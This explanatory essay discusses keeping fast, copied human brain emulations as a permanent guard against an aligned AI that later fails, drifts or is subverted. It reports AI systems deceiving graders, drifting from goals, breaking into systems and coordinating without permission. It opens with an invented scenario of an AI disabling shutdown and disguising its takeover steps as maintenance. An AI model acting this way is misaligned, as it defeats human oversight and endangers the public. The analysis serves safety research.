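# Capable uploaded humans as a hedge against aligned AI failing or drifting

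## What is the proposal, and what is it meant to guard against?

An upload is a particular person's mind running as software, which engineers would make by copying the working structure of that person's brain. Nobody has made one yet. Some people who think about AI safety argue that humanity should plan to keep uploads even after building an AI far more capable than people, and even with good reason to believe that AI is safe. The uploads would watch the AI, and they would be fast and numerous enough to notice if it went wrong and to act against it.

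Suppose a country uses one AI system to schedule its factories, ports and power stations and to command its air defences. Engineers test the system each time the government widens its authority, and for eleven years it passes every test. Then one night, in forty minutes, it moves fuel and munitions away from the units that could disable its data centres, changes the access codes at the power stations, and logs each step as maintenance. By the time an analyst opens the first log entry the next morning, nobody can switch the system off without also cutting off the hospitals and the water supply.

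The example is invented, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a country could arrive there without any seizure of power. Each gain in efficiency would deepen dependence on AI, and once AI-managed operations set the pace, only more AI could keep up. Markets and infrastructure would come to depend on AI so heavily that removing it would risk collapse, and people would lose the skills they would need to take charge again. Armed forces would have even less choice, because a force without AI would be no match for one with it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that military operations under AI control would become too opaque and complex for human oversight to be practical. These are projections, and their end point is a *handoff*, in which AI systems have the final say over most high-stakes decisions.

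In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) plan on the assumption that supervising a system more capable than the overseer is hard, and that it gets harder as the gap widens, especially at machine scale and speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the thinking people do.) They propose using AI systems to help oversee other AI systems. The upload proposal would instead run human minds on machines and have them do the overseeing.

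### The basic terms

An *aligned* AI reliably pursues what the people it serves want or would endorse. Nobody can observe this directly, so a developer who calls a system aligned usually means that it passed the available tests. "Judged aligned" is more accurate. The AI in the example was judged aligned for eleven years, but it may never have been aligned.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not single intellects and do many things worse than one person does. A large team of uploads would probably not qualify for the same reason, however fast it ran. So the proposal sets many minds of human quality against one of much higher quality, and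 its success depends heavily on whether speed and numbers can make up the difference.

A *hedge* is something people spend resources on because it limits the loss if their main plan fails. For example, a hospital keeps a diesel generator in case the grid fails, even though the generator sits idle on most days and doesn't make the grid more reliable. In this proposal, the main plan is the aligned AI and the uploaded humans are the hedge. The uploads don't need to run the economy as well as the AI does, but they must be able to stop or contain a failure.

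*Whole brain emulation* would produce an upload by scanning a brain and simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The first workable method may well destroy the brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a destructive method in which technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and then load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave.

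The word "emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe a system by a state x(t), a rule f that takes the present state and the input I to the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own rules F and G simulates the system if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if F also matches f, apart from a relabelling of the states, so that the outputs agree because the inner workings agree. Brains are probably chaotic, so two runs from almost identical starting points will eventually diverge, and no model could meet the strict standard for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already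 present in a living brain.

A language model trained on someone's diary can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025). If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, so the model tends to fail in situations unlike those in its training text. An AI turning against its operators after a decade of good service would be such a situation, so a model that only imitates a trusted person would be a poor guard against it.

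Sandberg and Bostrom also rank levels of success in brain emulation. The hedge requires what they call an individual brain emulation, which keeps most of one particular person's memories and skills, and that emulation must be able to do a demanding human job. The hedge can work even if we don't know whether the upload is conscious or is the same person as the original, because a copy that acts as the original would have can still guard against AI failing or drifting. Chalmers counts these questions among the hardest in philosophy, and they affect whether it is right to make uploads and whether anyone should volunteer.

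The technique is a long way from this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that piece.

### Speed, copies and storage

Uploads are interesting as a safeguard because software has three properties that brains lack.

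An upload can run fast. Its *speed-up factor* is the number of subjective years it lives through in one calendar year. The economist Robin Hanson calls an upload with a factor of 1,000 a "kilo-em" ("em" is short for emulation). For a kilo-em, one second in the outside world lasts about 17 subjective minutes. The forty minutes in the example would last almost four weeks, long enough to read the logs, argue about them, bring in colleagues and cut off the AI's access. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the cost of running an upload to rise roughly in proportion to its speed. On that assumption, a faster guard costs more per calendar day, but about the same per hour of thought.

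Even if the hardware works, fast uploads face two limits. Only their thinking speeds up, so a truck, a chemical reaction or a soldier walking to a switch takes as long as before. Distance also starts to matter. Hanson estimates that kilo-ems have to be within about 15 kilometres of one another to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable lag, so a team that needs to confer at full speed cannot spread out around the world. The AI would be running on fast hardware too, so the uploads' speed matters relative to the AI's. Biological humans seem unable to keep up at all. Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely.

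Software is also easy to copy. Operators with spare hardware could start a second upload from the first, with the same memories and habits, and the two would then begin to diverge. All the copies descended from one scanned person form a *lineage*. Operators could train one inspector and then make ten thousand copies, instead of training ten thousand people. In a talk on emulation and AI safety that presented joint work with Carl Shulman, the researcher Anna Salamon suggests that uploads would have fewer coordination problems than ordinary people do.

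Finally, an upload can be stored as a file. Hanson estimates that uploads could afford to archive a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. Copies stored out of the AI's reach would survive an attack on the running ones. Storage also allows a *saved-state reset*, in which operators replace a running upload with an earlier copy so that its values cannot drift far. Salamon describes this as rebooting from disk in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, and points out that "Big Brother" could use it to keep someone's goals the way it wants them.

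Hanson was describing a future economy, and Sandberg and Bostrom were describing a research programme. Neither work proposes uploads as a guard against a superintelligence. The claim that uploads would work as a safeguard is inferred from what they say about speed, copying and storage, and few authors have defended exactly this hedge.

### Four ways the AI could fail

The AI may never have been aligned, but pursued other goals from the start while doing well on the tests. It may have *drifted*, meaning its goals changed gradually after testing. It may make a mistake and cause harm it did not foresee while still trying to serve people. Or a person or another AI may have *subverted* it, secretly turning it to their own ends.

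Shah and colleagues classify the risks a little differently. Misalignment means that an AI knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. A mistake means that the AI did not know it would cause harm, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Misuse means that a user instructs the AI to do harm. They leave goal drift and new risks from superintelligence to future work, although a permanent watch would seem to matter most for drift. They also recognise structural risks, which are harms that arise from the interaction of many parties with no single one at fault. Uploads guarding one AI would do little to prevent those.

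An aligned AI could still be subverted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an aligned AGI would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk.

All four failures could look alike from the outside at first. In each case, the AI might move fuel and change access codes while the log describes the work as maintenance. An AI that had made an honest mistake would presumably help undo it once someone pointed it out, while an AI that had other goals or was serving someone else might resist or lie. The uploads would have to start responding before they knew which failure they were facing.

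### Two arguments that are easy to confuse with this one

Much of the writing on uploads and AI safety argues that uploads should come before superintelligence, so that they can build it safely. Salamon imagines a project with a four-year lead over its rivals. If it reached emulation first and ran its uploads at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of one researcher's plan for human uploads before 2040, presents a smaller version of the same idea, which is to "simply" run alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive. The Foresight Institute brought 60 experts to Berkeley in May 2024 to consider how emulation and neurotechnology could help with alignment.

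In this argument, uploads help build a safe AI, and their work is largely done once it exists. The hedge relies on them after that point. It could still make sense if the AI came first, and even if the AI helped make the uploads, though such help would raise obvious doubts about their independence. The hedge also requires uploads to remain in place permanently, which Salamon does not expect. She calls whole brain emulation "not a stable state", partly because uploads could design more powerful AI faster than ordinary researchers could. The two arguments overlap on monitoring. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon writes that uploads running at high speed and in many copies would make it easier to monitor later and less humanlike generations of AI.

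The other argument concerns human agency. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) considers a future in which people can no longer take any meaningful part in economic decisions, at any level. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count a permanent loss of influence over civilisation's course as an existential catastrophe, even if people stay alive and prosperous. On this view, humans should stay in control whether or not the AI is about to fail.

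The concern about human agency is separate from the safety argument. If everyone knew for certain that the AI would never fail, there would be no reason for a hedge, but there would still be a reason to care about agency. Conversely, a few hundred uploads in a guarded data centre might protect everyone from a rogue AI while eight billion people still had no say in anything. The two concerns are connected, because Sienicki and Sienicki do not regard delegation alone as disempowerment. People may delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, institutions that can revise the arrangement, and options for replacing what they have delegated to. Capable uploads might be one such option. But preserving agency and providing insurance have different standards of success, and support for one aim is not evidence for the other.

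### What the hedge requires

No author supplies a standard list of conditions, but five follow from what a backup of this kind has to do.

1. Uploads exist, in working order, by the time the AI could do irreversible harm.
2. They keep pace with the AI well enough to notice a failure and to act while action still helps.
3. They fail separately from the AI. A *common-cause failure*, a single event or flaw that disables both the main system and its backup, would leave no hedge at all.
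4. They stay trustworthy. Uploads could drift or suffer subversion too, and they start out with human loyalties. As the essay *3. Uploading* points out, uploads are not automatically aligned with humanity or with one another, because humans are not.
5. They do not cause the disaster themselves, for instance by provoking *pre-emption*, an attack by a party that expects to be attacked or to be weaker later.

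Some failures would be worse than others. If the uploads arrive too late, cannot keep up, or fail along with the AI, humanity has mostly wasted its money and perhaps gained some false confidence. If they turn on the people they were supposed to protect, or their existence starts a war, humanity would have been safer without them.

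## Who has argued for keeping capable uploaded humans, and why?

The case for this hedge combines ideas from different people, who were mostly writing about how to build AI safely or how humans could stay competitive with machines. Nearly all of them pictured uploads arriving before superintelligence. In the hedge, the AI comes first and seems to be working, so some of their arguments don't apply.

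### Emulation as a stepping stone

In the joint work with Shulman, Salamon names four possible futures that would last, which are totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. (An intelligence explosion is runaway improvement that begins once AI systems can design better AI systems.) Business as usual and a world of brain emulations would not last, so in the talk Salamon asks whether passing through emulation would make a good final outcome more likely, and thinks it probably would.

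One reason is lead time. Fast uploads would turn a four-year head start into 4,000 subjective years. Salamon bases the four years on the American lead in building the nuclear bomb. A project that far ahead would be much less tempted to skimp on safety to win a race.

Another reason is that uploads are a "relatively known quantity" compared with AI. They would have human values, though Salamon showed a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate the downsides. Because people already know roughly what humans are like, they could design much of the safety infrastructure before the technology arrived. Operators could also test one person repeatedly from the same saved copy, then give that copy a narrow role in a system more predictable than any individual in it. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and grants that moral objections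 might rule this approach out.

The talk also borrows a joke from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Salamon argues that this would stop being true for uploads, because faster computers would speed them up too. If chips double in speed, an experimental AI runs twice as fast, but so do the uploads watching it, so the AI seems no faster to them. This applies only to hardware, since a better algorithm would improve the AI without improving the uploads.

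Salamon expects a world of uploads to be unstable for several reasons besides their ability to build AI. The brain looks like "spaghetti code", but uploads could still try variations on it and copy whichever worked. A single clan of copies could take over, by economic means or hacking. Long competition could also eliminate human values that don't help anyone do a job. Uploads kept as a guard against aligned AI failing or drifting would face all of these dangers.

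### The argument from familiarity

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the most widely discussed version of the claim that emulations are safer than other kinds of AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists three reasons from it. First, people have long experience with other humans, so they should be able to predict emulations, and emulations should be able to understand people. Second, emulations should inherit human motives and values. Third, emulation requires huge investments in scanning equipment, so people should be able to anticipate it and prepare, whereas a single insight could suddenly speed up other kinds of AI.

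*NeuroAI for AI Safety* finds flaws in all three. People may not be able to predict a mind that runs much faster than theirs. Human motives include aggression and a desire for power. Crude early emulations might also speed up work on better ones, making the transition faster than expected. Still, the paper points out that emulations need only be safer than other routes to human-level AI to be an improvement.

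Bostrom had his own doubts, according to *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of a reading group on his book. He observed that people know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and that engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand, whereas nobody designed the brain that way. He also noted that preserving someone's values might take a more accurate emulation than preserving their ability to work. This matters for a guard because an upload might inspect data centres as skilfully as the original person did and still have lost some of that person's loyalty or conscience. Its good work would then be poor evidence of its values, the same difficulty people have with an AI that has passed its tests.

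Daniel Eth argued more confidently, in *The technological landscape affecting artificial general intelligence* (2017), that it would be better to get emulation before AI built from scratch. An emulation would keep safeguards found in the human brain, such as compassion, while AI only loosely based on the brain might not. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Eth especially favours emulating particularly moral people. But the review also cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's worry that an emulation may not be as moral as the original, because its environment and abilities would be so different.

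The argument from familiarity is therefore strongest for a single upload running at ordinary speed in something like ordinary life. The hedge, however, needs thousands of copies of a few people, running very fast and holding power over everyone else. Nobody has experience of humans in that situation, and the closest historical examples, small groups with unchecked authority, are not encouraging.

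### Keeping up, and keeping a say

Randal Koene, a neural engineer, co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote uploading. In *Embracing competitive developments*, he argues that natural selection operates at every scale, and that minds able to adapt to many environments will come to occupy most of the space that intelligence occupies. Human minds evolved to help genes survive on Earth, but people care more about the survival of their own thoughts and characters, so Koene wants them to move their minds onto other hardware and adapt.

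Randal A. Koene thinks it important that humans remain the most mentally capable beings in their environment, according to *SIM video podcast interview with Dr. Randal A. Koene*, a written summary of a 2011 interview. He thinks uploading would give humans a chance to keep up with what AI and their other technologies can do, and that if they remain bystanders, they may never understand what their creations are doing.

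This comes closer to the hedge than the lead-time argument does, since it describes a lasting relationship between human minds and AI. But Koene's aim is for minds to survive by moving to new hardware, not for uploads to act as a guard. Uploads could achieve that aim while neglecting everyone who stayed biological. Koene also expects some thinking beings to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms (the parts of a mind that determine what it seeks), and sees evidence that humans have begun to. If he is right, an AI that was aligned when tested might not stay aligned, and the same applies to uploads. Koene sees people's ability to experiment on their own reward functions as an advantage of emulation, though he warns that most changes to human intelligence could endanger its survival.

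Koene (2024) also writes of a "hedge", but against AI progress stalling rather than against a successful AI later going wrong. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* recommends emulation research in case making AI systems ever larger stops producing progress and developers need new ideas from the brain.

At a workshop in March 2019, Koene asked whether emulation would reduce the danger from AI by letting humanity keep pace, or add to it, for instance if one malicious person uploaded themselves and dominated everyone else. Wiley (2019) reports in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, doubted that keeping pace was practical, just as little could have helped horses compete with cars. Tallinn also feared that uploads might gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity.

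Anders Sandberg, co-author of the emulation roadmap, described at the same workshop the failure that the hedge is meant for. His worst case was an AI that works reasonably well until some turning point, when it becomes dangerous and people can no longer avoid the danger. He wanted people to make the danger appear sooner, while the AI was still at an early and manageable stage. He did not suggest using uploads to watch for it.

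Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, makes the clearest case for keeping human minds at the top after the safety problem has been solved. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Buterin considers three bad futures. In the first, AI kills everyone. In the second, a totalitarian government rules with the help of AI. Even if people prevent both, they could end up in the third, where they are safe but live more or less as pets, with no say in what happens to the universe. Buterin thinks superintelligence will run the world in any case, because it is so much more powerful than ordinary intelligence. It could be AI or human, and he says human superintelligence "seems like the correct answer if we want to retain our agency".

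Buterin imagines a gradual path to merging with AI and uploading. Tools for working with AI would progress from keyboards to eye tracking and brain scanning, then to direct links between brains and computers. He says he could be totally wrong about the path and would like people to explore perhaps ten paths at once. Wiblin doubts that the human part of such a merger would contribute anything useful.

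Wiblin also questions the goal, because he enjoyed being a child in the care of adults he didn't fully understand and can imagine enjoying something similar again. Buterin answers that many people would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep, and points to people who keep working despite having tens of millions of dollars. This answer returns to the concern about agency rather than the safety argument. Buterin put the risk of a terrible outcome from AI at about 8 or 9 per cent, but his case for human superintelligence does not rest on that risk.

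### Which arguments survive if the AI comes first?

The lead-time argument mostly stops applying once a superintelligence exists. The 4,000 years are valuable because they come before anyone has built one. A superintelligence would also run on fast hardware, so it would have at least as much time to think in each calendar year as the uploads. Uploads might still use their speed to prepare for the next and more powerful AI, which would be useful but would not restore the head start. Bostrom's hope for a slower transition no longer applies either, because the transition has already happened.

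A major objection to emulation research, that it would help people build AI, also weakens once superintelligence exists, because the research then has much less to contribute. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a true human emulation might make itself more intelligent and then "somehow" stop AI from killing everyone. But it argues that a programme that solved anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would give AI developers useful ideas without producing an upload. Salamon raised a similar worry, since better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would all help people build brain-like AI. The objection is still as strong against starting the research now so that uploads are ready in time.

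Another of Bostrom's arguments applies here almost unchanged. He considered a world in which emulations come first and then build AI, and thought the AI would probably be easier to control if its controllers were closer to it in ability. That reasoning holds whichever comes first. If a fast team of uploads is closer to the AI's level than a committee of biological officials, it has a better chance of understanding what the AI is doing. Still, *Superintelligence 27* reports that he was unsure about the total risk. He thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but a second transition, to AI, would follow.

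Familiarity is still a reason to keep uploads, but a weaker one, partly because the comparison changes. Before anyone has built a superintelligence, people are comparing uploads with an unknown machine, but afterwards they are comparing them with a particular AI that may have served them well for years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* is right that if uploads *replace* a more dangerous kind of AI, they need only be safer than it. Uploads kept as a hedge would run alongside the AI and add to its dangers, so they would have to prevent more harm than they might cause, not just be safer than the AI.

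The balance argument still holds as well, but Buterin explains why a balance might not last. He was discussing a world of many competing AIs in which no single one could take over. The ratios of power between them stay fixed if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but a small lead widens if growth is faster than exponential. In the worst case, whoever first discovers a major breakthrough immediately pulls ahead of everyone else.

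A simple calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that an AI starts out 10 per cent more capable than the uploads guarding it, and that both double in ability every year. The AI stays 10 per cent ahead for ever. Now suppose instead that ability also speeds up the rate of improvement, so that each side's ability x follows

dx/dt = kx²,  which gives  x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

If k is 1, the uploads start at 1 and the AI starts at 1.1, then the AI is 22 per cent ahead at t = 0.5, 83 per cent ahead at t = 0.8, and eleven times as capable at t = 0.9. No real system follows this equation for long, since it reaches infinity in finite time. But it shows that uploads could be a credible check on an AI for most of the period and then stop being one fairly suddenly. To prevent this, people would have to hold back the AI's growth or let the uploads share in its improvements, though sharing them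 would make the uploads less familiar and perhaps less human.

### Recent statements

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which governments ban AI systems above a certain level and developers turn to brain emulation. Some people in the story feel reassured because humanity has a mostly non-catastrophic record of aligning human brains with human values. A small group warns that unaligned emulations could threaten humanity as humans threatened less capable hominid species. In the story, the emulations are modelled on the human brain but are not copies of particular people, and uploading is still a large technical leap away. The hedge relies on a known individual whose character others have had decades to judge, and these emulations could not offer that.

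The most detailed recent rejection is a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which calls the safety case for emulation weak. Besides raising objections about timing and cost, it disputes that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI. It argues that researchers can see much more of the inner workings of a language model than of an emulation, and will have spent far more effort on designing and testing the model. It adds that humans are not obviously trustworthy, and that even a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in the very strange circumstances it would face. The memo also argues that adding expensive emulations to oversight bodies would bring little benefit, since biological humans with AI tools could do the job. It gives a roughly 10 per cent chance that copies of trusted people offer a safety benefit not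 available more cheaply.

The memo is narrower in scope than the hedge, because it covers only the initial transition to human-level AI and the development of superintelligence, and explicitly sets aside any longer-term role for emulations. Its point about trust also does less to weaken the case for uploads as a backup to AI than as a replacement for it. A hospital's diesel generator may be less reliable than the grid, but the hospital keeps it because the two seldom fail together. Uploads could likewise be less trustworthy than the AI and still be worth having, as long as they did not go wrong when it did and could not do too much damage in the meantime. But the memo does undermine the common assumption that a guard must be safe because it is human.

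### The argument in premises

Put together from these sources, the case for the hedge looks like this:

1. An AI that passes every available test may still fail later, when people can no longer undo the harm. Sandberg's worst case has this form.
2. Biological people could not reliably catch and stop such a failure on their own. Koene and Buterin both expect unaided humans to fall far behind AI.
3. Overseers do better when they are closer to the AI in ability, and fast, numerous uploads would be closer than biological people. Bostrom supports the first half, and Salamon's remarks on speed and monitoring support the second.
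4. Uploads of well-chosen people would keep enough of their values to use their power on everyone's behalf. Eth and Salamon lean towards this. Bostrom gives reasons for and against, and the 2026 memo doubts it.
5. Uploads would be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the AI, or at the same time. None of these authors argues for this. It is an inference from the fact that a brain acquires its values by a different process from a trained AI.
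6. People could have uploads ready in time, and keep them, without excessive cost or a worse disaster. Salamon briefly raises the possibility that a partly controlled AI could make the uploads, which bears on timing. Koene worries about arms races. Nobody here defends the premise as a whole.

Therefore, people should keep capable uploads ready to act even after building an AI that they judge aligned.

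None of these authors states that conclusion, which depends on all six premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all six together about a 26 per cent chance. The proposal could still be worthwhile if, in most of the other 74 per cent of cases, it only wasted money and didn't cause new disasters, because insurance against a very large loss can be worth buying even when it may not pay out.

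## How could an AI that was judged aligned still fail later?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence about how one might fail comes from much weaker systems. The experiments described here used language models from 2024 to 2026, mostly on short tasks. They can show that a kind of failure happens in systems companies build, but they are only indirect evidence about a future superintelligence, whose developers may train it quite differently. None of them estimates the probability that such an AI would fail.

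### The AI may never have been aligned

Developers train AI partly by *reinforcement learning*. The AI attempts a task many times, a grader (usually a program or another AI) scores the attempts, and each update makes attempts like the highest-scoring ones more likely. The score depends on what the AI did, not on why it did it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a game-playing agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right, which earned the same score as long as the coin was there. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study how such unintended goals arise by testing agents from more than 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

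The unintended goal could be the score itself. Højmark and colleagues use the term *reward-seeker* for an AI that does whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Such an AI behaves just like an aligned one as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding job in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but they couldn't finish the job without it.

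The researchers tried this on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. A late version did so 87 per cent of the time in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an example, the late version wrote that it was about to commit "explicit deception" and went ahead. In a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, the late version's behaviour also depended much more on what the grader supposedly wanted.

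The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, on four saved versions and 14 coding evaluations. On average, the model sided with the grader more as the run went on. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, its behaviour changed much less. But this was one run of one model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that would do equally well in training, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

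Tests catch some misaligned models. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

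This case is reassuring about models that misbehave in front of testers, but less so about models that recognise a test. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code the user would have preferred. That was the right answer, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it hadn't thought it was being tested.

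The standard for judging an AI aligned also changes. OpenAI requires models like GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff use them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR found that many of them had coordinated without permission. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and raised its alignment thresholds, so a model that passed in June might have failed in September.

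Uploads guarding such an AI would have to find out whether it behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is scoring it. They should watch it most closely around the handoff because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, an AI that satisfies graders only to protect some other goal has no reason to continue once the graders lose their power over it.

### Its goals may drift

An AI's behaviour can drift even if nobody retrains it. Everything an AI agent has read and done during a task becomes part of the input to its next step, so its past conduct can influence what it does next.

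Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in a simulation where an agent manages a hedge fund. The agent has instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions instead, and no company's shares serve both goals. They measure drift as

D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − M) / B

where G is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in shares that serve the other goal, and B is the whole budget. A fund with 80 per cent in the right shares and 20 per cent in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2.

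Over 30 steps, drift stayed at almost exactly zero for every model except the older GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then let each model take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered across all versions of the experiment. How well a model followed its original instructions when later ones contradicted them was a poor predictor of whether it would drift.

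The simulation came from earlier work by Arike and colleagues, whose *Technical Report* (2025) looked for the cause of the drift. In one test, they filled the conversation with a single repeated word. In another, they filled it with repeated random sentences in place of the agent's replies. The agents drifted more in the second test, so copying the pattern of earlier replies seemed to matter more than the length of the conversation. If that holds for later systems, an AI that passes its tests today could go wrong by continuing the work of a predecessor that had already drifted. Its guards would need to check the records it inherits as well as the AI itself.

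Further training can change an AI's goals more deeply. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or power-seeking answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In later experiments, models that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave in other areas. Good behaviour may spread in the same way, since OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved its models' alignment more broadly. An update meant to change one skill can therefore change an AI's behaviour in areas nobody thought to retest.

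Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how a trait can spread even though nobody rewards it. They use the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. For a trait that someone can judge from an answer's text, it reduces to

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the trait's average level over all the AI's answers, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose 20 per cent of an AI's answers flatter the user. If an update multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95, the share of flattering answers rises to 24 per cent. This rise of 0.04 equals the covariance of s and ω. Flattery can increase this way even if the grader does not reward it directly, as long as flattering answers tend to score well for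 some other reason.

Soubki and colleagues studied a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They found that a trait with no effect on the score rose when it tended to accompany good answers and fell when it tended to accompany bad ones. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and the equation closely predicted how the model's tendency to follow wrong hints would change.

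Some traits may be favoured in almost any kind of training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking (working out what the grader will reward), over tricks that help with only one kind of test. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis, and in that model enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. For example, if reward-seeking lies behind one answer in a million and each update raises its odds by 10 per cent, it would account for half of all answers after about 145 updates.

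No single update in that example would look alarming. Guards who compared each month's AI with the previous month's could miss the change, so they would have to keep the version that passed the original tests and compare the current AI with it.

### An aligned AI can be wrong

Suppose an AI wants to end a region's water shortage, as people have asked it to. It misjudges how fast an aquifer refills and has robots drill 3,000 wells in six weeks. A human agency with the same mistaken belief might have drilled forty by then and noticed the water level falling. The AI does more damage because it is better at carrying out its plan.

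Searching through many plans also makes some errors more likely. If an AI estimates how good each plan is and picks the one with the highest estimate, it tends to pick a plan it has overrated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The best-looking of 10 plans will be overrated by about 1.5 units on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2. A superintelligence would presumably make smaller errors, and it could correct for the curse if it knew how large they were, but it might not know this in unfamiliar conditions.

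A misunderstanding can also look like drift. In the hedge fund simulation, GPT-5-mini often fell short of its goal until Menon and colleagues told it explicitly that it had to use the whole budget, including the shares it already held. After that it consistently followed the goal. Other models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones. An observer who saw only the trades could not have told whether these agents had changed their goal, misread their instructions or done the job badly.

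Checking whether the AI is lying would not catch an honest error, because the AI would believe what it said. The uploads would need their own measurements and understanding of the aquifer. They would also have to judge when to trust themselves over a mind that is usually right. Suppose the AI gets one major decision in a thousand badly wrong, and the uploads object to 90 per cent of its bad decisions and 5 per cent of its good ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of their objections would be correct. They should therefore start by asking for a delay or a further test, and shut the AI down only on much stronger evidence.

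### Someone may have subverted it

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people could use AI to seize power. Until now, a coup has needed the help of many people, any of whom might refuse or give the plan away. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. Senior insiders at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, and if those systems helped build the next generation of systems, they could pass it on to them.

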